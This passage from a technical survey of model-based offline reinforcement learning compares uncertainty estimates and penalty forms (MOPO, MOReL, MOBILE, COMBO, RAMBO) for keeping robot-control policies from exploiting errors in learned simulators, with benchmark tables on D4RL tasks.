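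### Replaying policies that exploit the model

Lu and colleagues tested the estimates on two D4RL robots, halfcheetah and hopper, using the physics engine to measure the actual errors. In one test, they trained models on one dataset and checked them on datasets that other policies had recorded with the same robot. A second test examined exploitation itself:

1. Train policies inside the learned model for 500 iterations, without any penalty.
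2. Pick the five policies whose returns the model overestimates most.
3. Run these policies in the model and record every estimate at every step.
4. Load each simulated state and action into the physics engine, and compare its next state with the model's prediction.

The table shows the rank correlation between each estimate and the squared prediction error. A value of 1 means the estimate ranks the errors perfectly, and 0 means it is unrelated to their order.

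| Estimate | Halfcheetah, other datasets | Halfcheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

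The ensemble standard deviation did best in every column, but only slightly better than the first two estimates. Leave-one-out divergence was almost useless. Lu and colleagues note that its inventors designed it for learning with much less data, and that likelihoods are notoriously sensitive.

On halfcheetah, every estimate that had worked on other datasets did clearly worse on the exploiting policies. The correlation for the ensemble standard deviation fell from 0.82 to 0.61. On hopper it did not fall, so exploitation does not always produce errors that are harder to rank. Still, a test on recorded data, even data from a different policy, can make an estimate look better than it would on exploiting policies.

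The ensemble standard deviation predicted the size of the errors less well than their order. For the exploiting policies on halfcheetah, its linear correlation with the error was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variance in the error. The reward penalty, λ times u, relies on a roughly linear relationship between u and the error.

The experiment may also understate the difficulty, because the policies trained without a penalty, so training did not steer them toward places where u was too low. But a policy that trains with a penalty will probably stay closer to the data, where the estimates should be better. The replay test cannot show which effect is larger.

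The first two estimates each take the largest of a set of values, which can only stay the same or rise when a network is added. Their scale therefore changes with the size of the ensemble, and a λ tuned for five networks may be wrong for ten. The ensemble standard deviation was much more stable. Adding networks did not reliably improve the correlations, and the best number of networks depended on the robot, the data and the estimate.

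### Wrong dynamics and unfamiliar states

Lu and colleagues found that prediction errors come in spikes rather than simply growing with a rollout's distance from the data. After a spike, the rollout can return to realistic states. The estimate u should therefore be judged by whether it catches the spikes.

Lu and colleagues marked the steps with the largest prediction errors and tested how well each uncertainty estimate, u, identified them. They then did the same for the steps farthest from the data, measuring the straight-line distance from each simulated state and action to the nearest recorded pair. The score is the probability that a marked step has a higher u than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance. With the cutoff at the 90th percentile, the ensemble standard deviation scored 0.90 for large errors and 0.79 for large distances. At the 99th percentile, it scored 0.93 for errors and 0.90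 for distances.

These scores make the alarm look more reliable than it would be in practice. For large errors, those above the 90th percentile, the average precision was 0.55, so nearly half of the flagged steps were false alarms, averaged over alarm settings. For rarer spikes, those above the 99th percentile, it was 0.25.

The estimates track the model's error more closely than distance from the data, so accurate predictions far from the data go largely unpenalised. This is useful when the policy must do something that isn't in the data. A model that has learned from data on straight running how legs push against the ground may also predict a turn correctly, and if the estimate stays low for that prediction, the policy can learn to turn. Lu and colleagues suggest that such accurate but unfamiliar transitions may account for much of the success of model-based methods. A rule that keeps the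 policy close to the recorded actions would exclude these transitions.

The same property can be dangerous. Lu and colleagues mention *feature collapse*, in which a network's internal representation places distant inputs close together. Every later layer then receives nearly the same input for an unfamiliar state as for a familiar one. If u is low for this reason and not because the prediction is right, the policy has found a simulator error that the penalty does not guard against.

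### Distance and density

Another approach penalises distance from the data directly. The simplest version sets u(s,a) to the average distance to the k nearest recorded transitions. This needs no ensemble, but it requires choosing a distance metric. For example, two points on either side of a wall have similar coordinates, but a robot may need a long detour to get from one to the other.

Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learn the distance from the dynamics. Their model first encodes a state and action as a short vector z and then decodes z into a distribution over the next state. To compare two transitions, they look for a path between the two vectors along which the decoder's output changes as little as possible:

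d(z₁,z₂) = smallest value, over paths from z₁ to z₂, of ∫ ‖change in the decoder's output‖ along the path

The decoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the full metric adds up the changes in both. A path is therefore long if it crosses a region where the predicted spread changes rapidly, even if the mean hardly changes. An ensemble of decoders adds some information about missing data. In a small world of four rooms joined by narrow passages, the learned distance between two points roughly matched the walking distance, while the straight-line distance between their vectors did not.

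With this distance as the penalty, the trained policies had higher returns than *MOPO* on seven of nine D4RL datasets. The largest relative gain was on walker2d medium, with a return of 1,269 against 518. But on hopper medium-expert, *MOPO* reached 1,063 and the new method 574. The *MOPO* figures came from the original paper and a different kind of model, so the distance may not fully explain the differences. A cleaner comparison kept the model and replaced the learned distance with the straight-line distance between vectors. The learned distance did better on eight of the nine datasets and on simulated driving tasks with only five recorded episodes each. The method was about five times slower than one that uses the decoder's variance, mostly because it has to search for the paths.

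Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, begin with ordinary distance to the nearest recorded point, and smooth it so that an optimiser can follow its slope:

d_σ(x)² = −σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + constant

Here x is a state-action pair, the xᵢ are the recorded pairs, and σ sets the amount of smoothing. As σ shrinks to zero, d_σ² approaches half the squared distance from x to the nearest recorded pair. If we center a normal distribution of width σ on each recorded pair and average them, d_σ² equals −σ² times the logarithm of the resulting density, up to an additive constant. Minimizing this smoothed distance to the data is therefore the same as maximizing the estimated density.

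Computing this distance requires a pass through the whole dataset for every query, and density models are hard to train in many dimensions. Suh and colleagues avoid both problems by learning only the gradient of the log density. They add noise to a recorded point and train a network to output the direction back to the original. This is *score matching*, the technique behind diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The gradient is enough for a planner that improves its actions by following gradients, but not for the standard training loop from the previous section, which needs a number to subtract from the reward.

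Distance has one theoretical advantage over disagreement. If the simulator's error can change by at most L per unit of distance, then

error at x ≤ error at the nearest recorded point + L × distance

If the error at the nearest recorded point is 0.1, L is 0.5 and the distance from that point to x is 2, the error at x is at most 1.1. Suh and colleagues propose estimating L from how fast the error changes between pairs of recorded points, but acknowledge that L is generally hard to obtain. The estimate could also be too low where it is needed, for example if a foot strikes an obstacle that isn't in the data.

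Suh and colleagues also show that ensemble disagreement can have low points far from any data. For example, if two networks each predict a single number, their disagreement is zero wherever their curves cross, even if both are badly wrong. An optimiser that follows the slope of the disagreement can settle at such a crossing. In an experiment on swinging up a pole attached to a cart, gradient-based planning with an ensemble penalty did worse than a search based on random sampling, and they believe these false low points were the cause.

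Distance and density measures have the opposite defect. They penalise a correct prediction as heavily as a wrong one at the same distance from the data. They suit tasks where the data already contain good behaviour and the model generalises poorly. When the policy has to go beyond the data, disagreement between networks is more promising, provided that the networks disagree where their predictions are wrong.

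### When every model makes the same mistake

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. For any set of predictions,

average squared error = (error of the average prediction)² + variance of the predictions

Suppose the foot's true speed in the sharp turn is 9. The networks predict 3, 5 and 7, so their average squared error is 18.7. Of this, 16 comes from the average prediction being wrong and 2.7 from disagreement between the networks. If they had predicted 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, the error from the average would still be 16, and disagreement would add 0.007. The simulator would be nearly as wrong, but u would be almost zero apart from predicted noise.

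The networks in an ensemble are likely to share mistakes because they usually have the same architecture and training procedure and learn from the same recordings. If the robot never carried a load in those recordings, none of the networks can learn from them how a load affects its motion. An ensemble of physics engines with different friction values has the same problem if every engine models the robot's links as perfectly rigid.

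*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which the variance across an ensemble stays above some positive level away from the training data. Under those conditions, the ensemble members cannot agree completely there, but the variance can still be far smaller than the error.

Narrow data seem to make the problem worse. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) trained models on camera images of a simulated walker, each on a different dataset, and measured each model's ensemble disagreement on 1,024 states from a random policy. The model trained on expert data should have had the highest disagreement, since an expert's smooth walking looks very different from random movement. But its average was 0.262, compared with 0.341 for the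 model trained on a mediocre policy's data. Policies trained with this penalty on the expert data scored 4.8 out of 100, whereas simple imitation of the expert scored 91.5.

This is only suggestive, because the experiment measured disagreement rather than error on those states, and models that learn their own internal representations may not share a scale. The paper also offers the technical explanation that the ensemble predicted only one of the two parts of the model's internal state.

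### Learned simulators that work from images

The ensemble standard deviation is still the usual choice. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes it as the measure existing model-based methods use, and adds that inaccurate estimates often lead to worse policies and weak generalisation. *IPD* (2026), another offline method, notes a more basic problem with networks that output normal distributions, whose predicted variances can collapse or explode during training. It measures disagreement with the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares whole distributions but is still easy to compute.

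Recent tests suggest that disagreement is less dependable in *latent* models than it was in the replay test on halfcheetah and hopper. A latent model compresses each camera image into a vector, the *latent state*, and predicts how that vector changes. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the architecture behind Dreamer, a widely used family of latent models, on four simulated robot tasks with five training runs each. They trained five networks to predict the next latent state and measured how much the networks disagreed over 50-step rollouts.

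Disagreement reflected uncertainty about a single step, but not the error that accumulated over a rollout. In a conventional model, a rollout from an unfamiliar state tends to become unstable, and disagreement rises with the error. Latent rollouts instead drifted back towards regions that the training data covered well. Disagreement fell there, even though the predicted body positions no longer matched what the same actions produced in the real system. If most of the data show steady running, a rollout that begins with a stumble may turn into steady running that would not occur in the real system, and the predicted return is then too high. Berger and colleagues describe their account of this drift as an observation, not a definitive finding, because part of it rests on two-dimensional plots.

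A penalty can still work when disagreement is low late in a rollout where the model has wrongly turned a stumble into running. By the telescoping lemma, the gap in return is a sum of one-step errors, and most of the gap may come from the few steps where the model made that mistake. However, the penalty at those steps has to be as large as all the extra reward that the false recovery makes available later. If the stumble really leads to a state with a value of 20 and the model predicts one with a value of 90, a penalty of 5 for a brief disagreement is too small to deter the policy.

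Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a similar limit in a later Dreamer model. Disagreement ranked errors well near the training data but less well farther away. Combining disagreement with a measure of how well the data support a state did not fix this in either of Vakalis's two transfer tests. The combined score ranked errors on held-out cases less well, while disagreement alone remained informative.

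The same study shows why it matters which error u tracks. Vakalis used three copies of another latent model to predict how a change of action would affect the torso speed of a simulated cheetah five steps later. Their predictions were worse than assuming no effect. Yet the overall predicted change in the latent state was in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). The part of the predicted change that determined speed was almost at right angles to the true one and about twice as large. An estimate that averages over the whole state could miss such an error, which is one argument for measuring uncertainty in the value instead. The severe version of this failure did not appear in a second architecture, so it is not a general property of latent models.

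Some recent work trains an uncertainty estimate on the simulator's actual errors. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) presents a video model that outputs its confidence in each part of the frame. In one clip of a robot reaching for a pot, the model adds a nonexistent green object to the gripper, and the uncertainty map marks the object in red. This clip is only an illustration, but uncertainty generally rose with the error in the video.

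*HaWMPO* (2026) uses a separate network to score each eight-frame piece of generated video. To train this network, the method generates video for action sequences that a real robot has already carried out and compares it with the real footage on image content, depth, motion and picture quality. Because the training signal comes from real footage and not from other models, such a network can learn to flag a mistake that every member of an ensemble would make. But it can learn only from recorded actions, including the failed attempts that *HaWMPO* deliberately keeps, and a policy in training may choose actions unlike any of them.

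## Forms of the penalty

*MOPO* lowers the reward at each simulated step by λu(s,a). Other methods end the rollout, lower the estimated value of the next state, or change the simulator. All of these lower the estimated return of a policy that enters regions where the simulator may be wrong, but they differ greatly in how they penalize a brief visit.

Suppose a robot takes five steps and earns a reward of 1 for each, so its undiscounted return is 5. The simulator is reliable except at the third step, where the robot treads on a loose stone and the networks in the ensemble predict different positions for its foot.

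### Deducting from the reward at each step

Under the graded penalty in *MOPO*, if λ is 1 and u is 2 at the stone and 0 elsewhere, the robot loses 2 by crossing the stone, and its return is 3. It earns its full reward again once it is past the stone, so the policy will cross an uncertain stretch if enough reward lies beyond it. For example, the robot would cross if the best route around the stone had a return of 2.5.

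The deduction's weakness is that it has no fixed relation to what the policy can gain from a simulator error. If the simulator wrongly put the robot on a path worth 50 after the stone, a deduction of 2 would not keep the policy away. Small deductions can also add up, so a hundred steps that each lose 0.05 lose 5 in total, more than the deduction at the stone, even if the simulator is accurate enough at every step.

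### Stopping at a threshold

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divided all state–action pairs into known and unknown ones. According to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this division is the main difference between MOReL and the graded penalty, and the two algorithms otherwise work in a similar way. MOReL adds an artificial state, HALT, to the simulator:

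- If u(s,a) is above a threshold, the next state is HALT. Otherwise it is the simulator's prediction.
- The system never leaves HALT, and every step there has a reward of −κ. All other rewards stay the same.

The estimate u is the largest pairwise difference between the predictions of four networks. With a threshold of 1 and κ = 1, the robot keeps its reward of 1 at the stone and then gets −1 for each of the last two steps, so its return falls from 5 to 1. The working code imposes a larger penalty. It ends the rollout at the unknown step and assigns one large negative reward, which for the hopper robot was 50 below the lowest reward in the data. With a reward of −50 at the stone, the return would be −48.

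For the guarantee, Kidambi and colleagues assume that the simulator's total variation distance from reality is at most α for every known pair. Let R be the largest absolute reward, and set κ = R. Let T be the first step at which the best policy π* takes an unknown action in the real system, with T infinite if it never does. Leaving aside errors in the starting states and in the optimisation, the trained policy π̂ satisfies

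η(π*) − η(π̂) ≤ 4γRα/(1−γ)² + (2R/(1−γ)) · E[γᵀ]

The first term covers errors among the known pairs and has the same squared horizon as the bound in *MOPO*. The second covers the return the policy gives up by never entering the unknown region. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, and the second term is 1.3 if the best policy first takes an unknown action at step 500 and 73 if it does so at step 100. More data reduces α, and according to *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020), the second term remains when the dataset is large.

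No offline algorithm can do much better than this in the worst case. Kidambi and colleagues prove this with an example in which the states form a row and only one of three actions leads towards the reward. For most of the states, the data do not show which action that is, so any learned policy may take so long to reach the reward that discounting makes it almost worthless. The unavoidable loss matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor.

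Another test on the hopper robot varied the threshold, which is a multiple of the largest disagreement in the recorded data. In this test, the rollout ended at an unknown pair, with no negative reward.

| Threshold | Return in the simulator | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| None | 3,656 | 2,810 |

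Up to a threshold of 1, the simulated return is below the true one, as the theory requires. Above that it is too high, which is the mark of exploitation. The strictest threshold did more damage than having none at all. Kidambi and colleagues explain that frequent, abrupt endings make the return a jagged function of the policy, which is hard to optimise. (The size of the negative reward mattered little on their tasks, provided it was not above zero.)

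A threshold has three weaknesses. The robot cannot take even one uncertain step to reach safe ground beyond it. Pairs just below the threshold incur no deduction, so the policy can still exploit errors among the known pairs. Ending a rollout also deters the policy only if continuing would earn more reward than halting. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method of this type, gives the halting state a reward of zero. If a task subtracted reward for energy use at every step and gave little reward in return, the policy would head for the unknown region because halting there would end the deductions. The reward scale or a negative reward for halting has to prevent this.

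### Deducting from the value target

The graded penalty and the threshold both react to disagreement about the next state, whether or not it affects the outcome. A training algorithm can measure the effect on the outcome with its value network Q(s,a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The network learns from targets of the form

r(s,a) + γQ(s′,a′)

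where s′ is the predicted next state and a′ is the policy's action there. The error in this target is called the *Bellman error*. Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced MOBILE, which penalises an estimate of this error. Sun and colleagues describe the next-state penalty in *MOPO* as a loose bound on it. The slipping foot from the derivation of that penalty shows how loose such a bound can be: the true difference in value was 3, and the bound was 10.

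One update of MOBILE works roughly as follows.

1. Draw several possible next states from the learned models.
2. Let the policy choose an action in each, and compute the target that each would give.
3. Measure the spread of these targets and subtract λ times the spread from the target used for training.
4. Train the value network on the lowered target, and then train the policy to choose actions with high values.

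As in pessimistic value iteration, this is equivalent to a reward penalty. What differs from *MOPO* is the quantity that the penalty measures.

At the loose stone, two steps with a reward of 1 each remain. If the networks disagree about whether the foot slides left or right but the robot keeps walking either way, every predicted state is worth 2, so the standard deviation of the values is 0 and there is no penalty. If half the networks predict that the robot stays upright, which is worth 2, and the other half predict a fall, which is worth 0, the average value and the standard deviation are both 1. With λ = 1, the penalised value is then 0, the same as the value after a fall. The next table compares the deductions, assuming that disagreement about the next state is equally large in both cases. They are subtracted from the average return without a penalty, which is 5 if the robot walks on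 and 4 if it may fall.

| Form | Foot slides, robot walks on | Robot may fall |
|---|---|---|
| Graded deduction, λu = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold, −1 per step in HALT | 4 | 3 |
| Threshold, one reward of −50 | 53 | 52 |
| Value deduction, λ = 1 | 0 | 1 |

The size of the penalty depends on its weight, λ. The theoretical weight in *MOPO* is 99 for γ = 0.99, so a step at which the simulator is completely unreliable loses 99, as much as the robot could earn afterwards. At this weight, a graded penalty therefore deters the robot about as strongly as halting the episode. In practice, engineers reduce λ to around 1, which permits short excursions into unreliable regions.

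Timing can also change the threshold deduction. If the loose stone came at the first step and the foot only slid, a threshold with −1 per step would deduct 8 instead of 4, since four steps would remain. The graded deduction would still be 2.

Sun and colleagues report that their estimate came much closer to the true Bellman error than the alternatives they compared, and that MOBILE outperformed earlier methods on most tasks in the D4RL and NeoRL benchmarks. However, the penalty depends on a value network that is still learning. If that network has not learned that a fall is bad, it will assign similar values to standing and falling, and the penalty will vanish at the step where it is needed. *VIPO*, a later method, addresses unreliable uncertainty estimates by using feedback from the value estimates to train the simulator.

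### Removing the sampling noise

Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, identify a different problem with MOBILE. They write its penalty as the variance of the targets over sampled next states, typically ten, which is too few to estimate a variance well.

If the targets are normally distributed, the standard deviation of ten samples will be less than 61% of the true value about one time in 20. For the penalty to be large enough in 95% of cases, λ must therefore be about 1.6 times as large as it would be if the true spread were known. This larger λ also applies to states where the samples gave the right spread or one that was too large, so the policy avoids some states only because the estimate is noisy. The noise also changes the penalty from one update to the next, which slows training.

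Akgül and colleagues prove a bound for sampling methods that shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The bound also contains the factor R/(1−γ), which is about 1,170 for halfcheetah. They call the bound "prohibitively loose", so it supports the direction of the argued effect more than its size.

Their own method, MOMBO, computes the spread without sampling. It starts with the mean and variance of the predicted next state and passes both through the value network layer by layer. A neuron with weights θ and bias b turns inputs with means μ and variances σ² into a sum with

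mean = Σθᵢμᵢ + b  and  variance = Σθᵢ²σᵢ²

The next operation in the network, max(0,x), replaces negative numbers with zero. If x is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the result has

mean = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. A similar formula gives the variance. An input with mean 0 and variance 1, for example, comes out with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. MOMBO treats this output as normally distributed again and continues to the next layer. At the end, it subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean value. This takes two passes through the network, where sampling ten states takes ten.

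The result is repeatable but not exact, because the variance formula treats a neuron's inputs as independent. Tracking how they vary together would take too much computation. When two inputs rise and fall together, the formula understates the variance of their sum and overstates the variance of their difference. In an illustration by Akgül and colleagues, moment propagation gives a similar mean to 10,000 samples but a much smaller variance. They present this as greater precision, but 10,000 samples should measure the spread to within a few per cent, so the smaller figure may be an underestimate. In their benchmark tests, MOMBO learned faster than the sampling methods and ended with about the same performance.

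### Lowering values without an uncertainty estimate

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, dropped the uncertainty estimate altogether. They extended conservative Q-learning, a method without a simulator that lowers the values of actions missing from the data. Each update of COMBO runs the current policy in the simulator, trains the value network and then improves the policy. The value network minimises

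β · (average Q over simulated pairs − average Q over recorded pairs) + ½ · (average squared error from the target)

The first part pushes down the values of state–action pairs that the policy visits in the simulator, and pushes up the values of recorded ones. If the network could set each value separately, the result would equal the ordinary target minus

β · (ρ − d) / m

Here ρ is the share of a pair in the simulated rollouts, d is its share in the recorded data, and m is its share in the mixture of both that the network trains on. Suppose the mixture is half recorded and half simulated. If a pair makes up 4% of the rollouts and 1% of the data, then m = 2.5% and the pair's reward falls by 1.2β. If the percentages are reversed, its reward rises by 1.2β. If a pair never occurs in the data, its reward falls by 2β, no matter how rarely the policy visits it or how well the simulator predicts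 it.

Yu and colleagues prove that for a large enough β, the average estimated value over the starting states is no higher than the true one, though the necessary β may be very large. They also prove that the trained policy does at least as well as the policy that recorded the data, up to an error that comes mainly from the limited number of recordings and the bias of the simulator. The share of recorded transitions in the mixture determines how much each source contributes.

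Yu and colleagues found that COMBO did well on tasks that require new behaviour, even though it has no way to reward a simulator for predicting correctly outside the data. They used the jumping and angled-running tasks from *MOPO* and added one in which a robot arm had to close a door after learning from recordings of doors being opened. The first two rows of the table give returns, and the last gives success rates.

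| Task | Graded deduction (MOPO) | Threshold (MOReL) | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, jumping | 4,017 | 3,229 | 5,309 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,777 |
| Arm, closing a door | 65.8% | 42.9% | 98.3% |

*COMBO* attributes the gap to uncertainty estimates failing when the policy has to go far beyond the data. On the first two tasks, a straight line fitted from the largest predicted variance to the simulator's actual error predicted that error poorly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in *MOPO* even a penalty based on the true error did slightly worse on the jumping task than the estimated one. A perfect estimate would therefore probably not have closed the gap. COMBO's implementation largely follows MOPO's apart from the value update, so the difference in how the two methods lower values is a plausible cause, but their tuning also differed.

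COMBO's characteristic failure is that the policy can get stuck at a local maximum. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) shows this on a task with a single action between −1 and 1, where the data cover four narrow ranges of actions with different average rewards. COMBO lowers the values between these ranges from the start, so each range becomes a separate peak. A policy that improves by small steps may climb a low peak and stay there, because every small change lowers its estimated value. In one run, the policy settled on a range with an average reward of 1.25 when another range averaged 1.5.

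### Training the simulator against the policy

Rigter and colleagues' method, RAMBO, changes the simulator's predictions of the next state and the reward instead of subtracting a penalty. In theory, it looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst plausible simulator, where a simulator is plausible if its predictions on the recorded data stay close, on average, to those of the best-fitting model. Nothing restricts its predictions outside the data. If the real system is among the plausible simulators, the worst-case return is a lower bound on the true return. The soft worst case in the derivation of reward penalties is similar, but it uses a formula where RAMBO trains an adversary.

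Finding the exact worst case is impractical, so RAMBO alternates between two kinds of training. The policy trains on short rollouts and recorded data, as in *MOPO*. The simulator then trains to minimise

w · (the policy's return in the simulator) − (average log-probability of the recorded transitions)

The first term makes the simulator pessimistic away from the data, and the second keeps it accurate on the data. To compute the first term, the algorithm simulates a transition and compares r + γV(s′) with the predicted return, Q(s,a). Training then makes the transition less likely if it turned out better than predicted, and more likely if it turned out worse. The weight w is usually 0.0003, so that the recorded transitions dominate wherever there are any.

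Rigter and colleagues illustrate the effect with a system whose data cover only actions between −0.3 and 0.3. An ordinary learned simulator predicted better outcomes above that range, and the policy chose an action near 1. After 15 rounds of adversarial training, the simulator predicted poor outcomes outside the range, and the policy chose about 0.3, the best action in the data. In the task with four ranges, RAMBO averaged 1.49 over 20 runs and COMBO averaged 1.41. RAMBO starts optimistic and gradually becomes pessimistic, so the policy can move between ranges before the values there fall, but training may take longer.

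The two terms are hard to balance. If w is too high, training can become unstable and the estimated values extremely negative. If it is too low, the adversary has no effect. The adversary can also replace a correct prediction outside the data with a disastrous one, because only the recorded transitions limit how it can change the simulator.

In 2022, Rigter and colleagues reported an average score of 69 on the twelve D4RL robot datasets, and 58 when they removed the adversary. The adversary's effect was more uneven than these averages show. The 69 includes four datasets on which the best setting they found had w = 0, which turns the adversary off. Their results for five-step rollouts use one fixed w on all datasets, so they allow a more direct comparison. The scores below are averages over the four datasets for each robot.

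| Robot | With adversary | Without adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 70 | 68 |
| Hopper | 73 | 44 |
| Walker2d | 43 | 59 |

The adversary helped greatly on hopper, made almost no difference on halfcheetah, and hurt performance on walker2d, where scores also varied widely between runs.

### Comparing the forms on one benchmark

Rigter and colleagues also collected scores for four of the methods on the same version of the D4RL data. This matters because the original papers used different versions, and the newer one contains recordings of better behaviour. The averages by robot were:

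| Robot | Graded deduction (MOPO) | Threshold (MOReL) | COMBO | RAMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 61 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Hopper | 24 | 88 | 74 | 74 |
| Walker2d | 18 | 65 | 59 | 63 |
| All | 34 | 64 | 64 | 69 |

The threshold did far better than the graded deduction on hopper and walker2d, but clearly worse on halfcheetah. One possible reason is that hopper and walker2d end an episode when the robot falls, while halfcheetah episodes always run to full length. A halt is about the right penalty when one bad step can lose the robot all later reward, but it is too severe when the robot can recover.

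The table cannot establish this, because the methods differ in much more than the form of the penalty. MOReL used rollouts of 400 or 500 steps, while MOPO mostly used rollouts of one or five, and the two trained their policies with different algorithms. RAMBO without its adversary has no explicit pessimism, yet it averaged 58, compared with 34 for the graded deduction. The rest of the training procedure can evidently matter more than the choice between two forms of penalty.

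The graded deduction and the threshold both scored 0 on each of six further datasets, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. RAMBO averaged 11 and COMBO 23, while the best method without a simulator averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues suggest that policies trained in learned simulators are too aggressive here and run into the walls.

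## Choosing the penalty weight

The theoretical penalty weight λ assumes that the uncertainty estimate u is a bound on the total variation distance, but practical estimates come in other units. If the networks in an ensemble disagree about the position of a robot's foot, u may be 0.02 in metres or 2 in centimetres, and λ has to be 100 times larger in metres to give the same penalty. λ therefore converts u into units of reward, but it also sets how cautious the policy should be, which Ni and colleagues call the degree of pessimism. As a result, the size of λ alone is not enough to tell how cautious a policy is.

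*MOPO* advises users to choose a larger λ if u underestimates the true error, and a smaller one if u overestimates it substantially. This advice is hard to apply, because a user who knew how far off u was could correct u directly.

A published weight can also have much less effect than it appears to. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026) examines a controller for start-ups and grade changes in industrial processes. The controller weighs the predicted return of an action against a penalty for unfamiliar state–action pairs. At the published weight, the penalty varied about 10,000 times less than the predicted return. It still changed the chosen action when several candidates had nearly equal predicted returns, and paired runs with and without the penalty diverged from the first move. But a penalty that small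 can only break near-ties, so it could not stop the controller from choosing an action whose return the predictor greatly overestimated.

### The three routes under different weights

In the three-route example, the simulated returns are 6 for A, 10 for B and 8 for C, and the true returns are 6, 2 and 8. Suppose an ensemble now gives summed uncertainties of 0.2 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C. The table shows the penalised returns.

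| λ | A | B | C | Route taken | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 8 | B | 2 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 8 | 6.5 | B | 2 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 6 | 5 | B | 2 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 4 | 3.5 | A | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | A | 6 |

Route B scores highest if the penalty weight λ is below 2.22, and route A scores highest if λ is above it. Route C, the best in reality, never scores highest because it beats A only if λ is below 1.54 and beats B only if λ is above 4.

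If C's uncertainty were 0.5, C would win for any λ between 1.33 and 6.67. C can win for some λ exactly when its uncertainty is below 1.1.

In the table, the estimate correctly gives B the largest uncertainty. C loses because its estimated uncertainty is three quarters of B's, even though the simulator makes no error there, and changing λ does not change that ratio. If C's estimated uncertainty were higher than B's, every increase in λ would penalize C more than B, and C could never overtake B. When no λ gives a good policy, the uncertainty estimate u may need fixing.

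How much reward the robot loses from a wrong λ depends on the alternatives. With C's uncertainty at 0.5, a λ that is too small sends the robot along B, which earns 6 less than C, while a λ that is too large sends it along A, which earns only 2 less. It would therefore be sensible to err on the large side. But if the only familiar alternative were to stand still and earn nothing, a λ that is too large would reduce the robot's reward by 8.

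### Tuning on the benchmark

According to Lu and colleagues, *MOPO* chose λ for each environment from two values, 1 and 5. In the example with C's uncertainty at 0.5, λ = 1 selects B and λ = 5 selects C, so this search would succeed. If another ensemble's uncertainties were ten times smaller, the useful range would be 13.3 to 66.7, and both 1 and 5 would select B.

Lu and colleagues searched much more widely on the twelve D4RL datasets, using Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial based on the results so far. They varied λ, the type of uncertainty estimate, the number of networks (up to 15) and the rollout horizon (up to 50 steps). In the table, "original" is the score of their own implementation with the settings from *MOPO*.

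| Dataset | Estimate | λ | Horizon | Original | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah random | Ensemble standard deviation | 6.64 | 12 | 32.7 | 31.7 |
| Halfcheetah mixed | Ensemble variance | 0.96 | 37 | 52.8 | 58.0 |
| Halfcheetah medium | Ensemble variance | 5.92 | 6 | 46.5 | 45.7 |
| Halfcheetah medium-expert | Largest predicted variance | 4.56 | 5 | 67.6 | 104.2 |
| Hopper random | Ensemble standard deviation | 4.46 | 47 | 4.2 | 12.1 |
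| Hopper mixed | Largest predicted variance | 5.90 | 5 | 66.7 | 90.8 |
| Hopper medium | Ensemble standard deviation | 37.28 | 42 | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | Largest predicted variance | 39.08 | 43 | 24.9 | 105.8 |
| Walker2d random | Ensemble variance | 0.21 | 12 | 13.6 | 21.7 |
| Walker2d mixed | Ensemble standard deviation | 2.48 | 47 | 37.6 | 65.8 |
| Walker2d medium | Ensemble standard deviation | 5.28 | 14 | −0.1 | 79.7 |
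| Walker2d medium-expert | Ensemble standard deviation | 0.99 | 37 | 46.2 | 97.1 |

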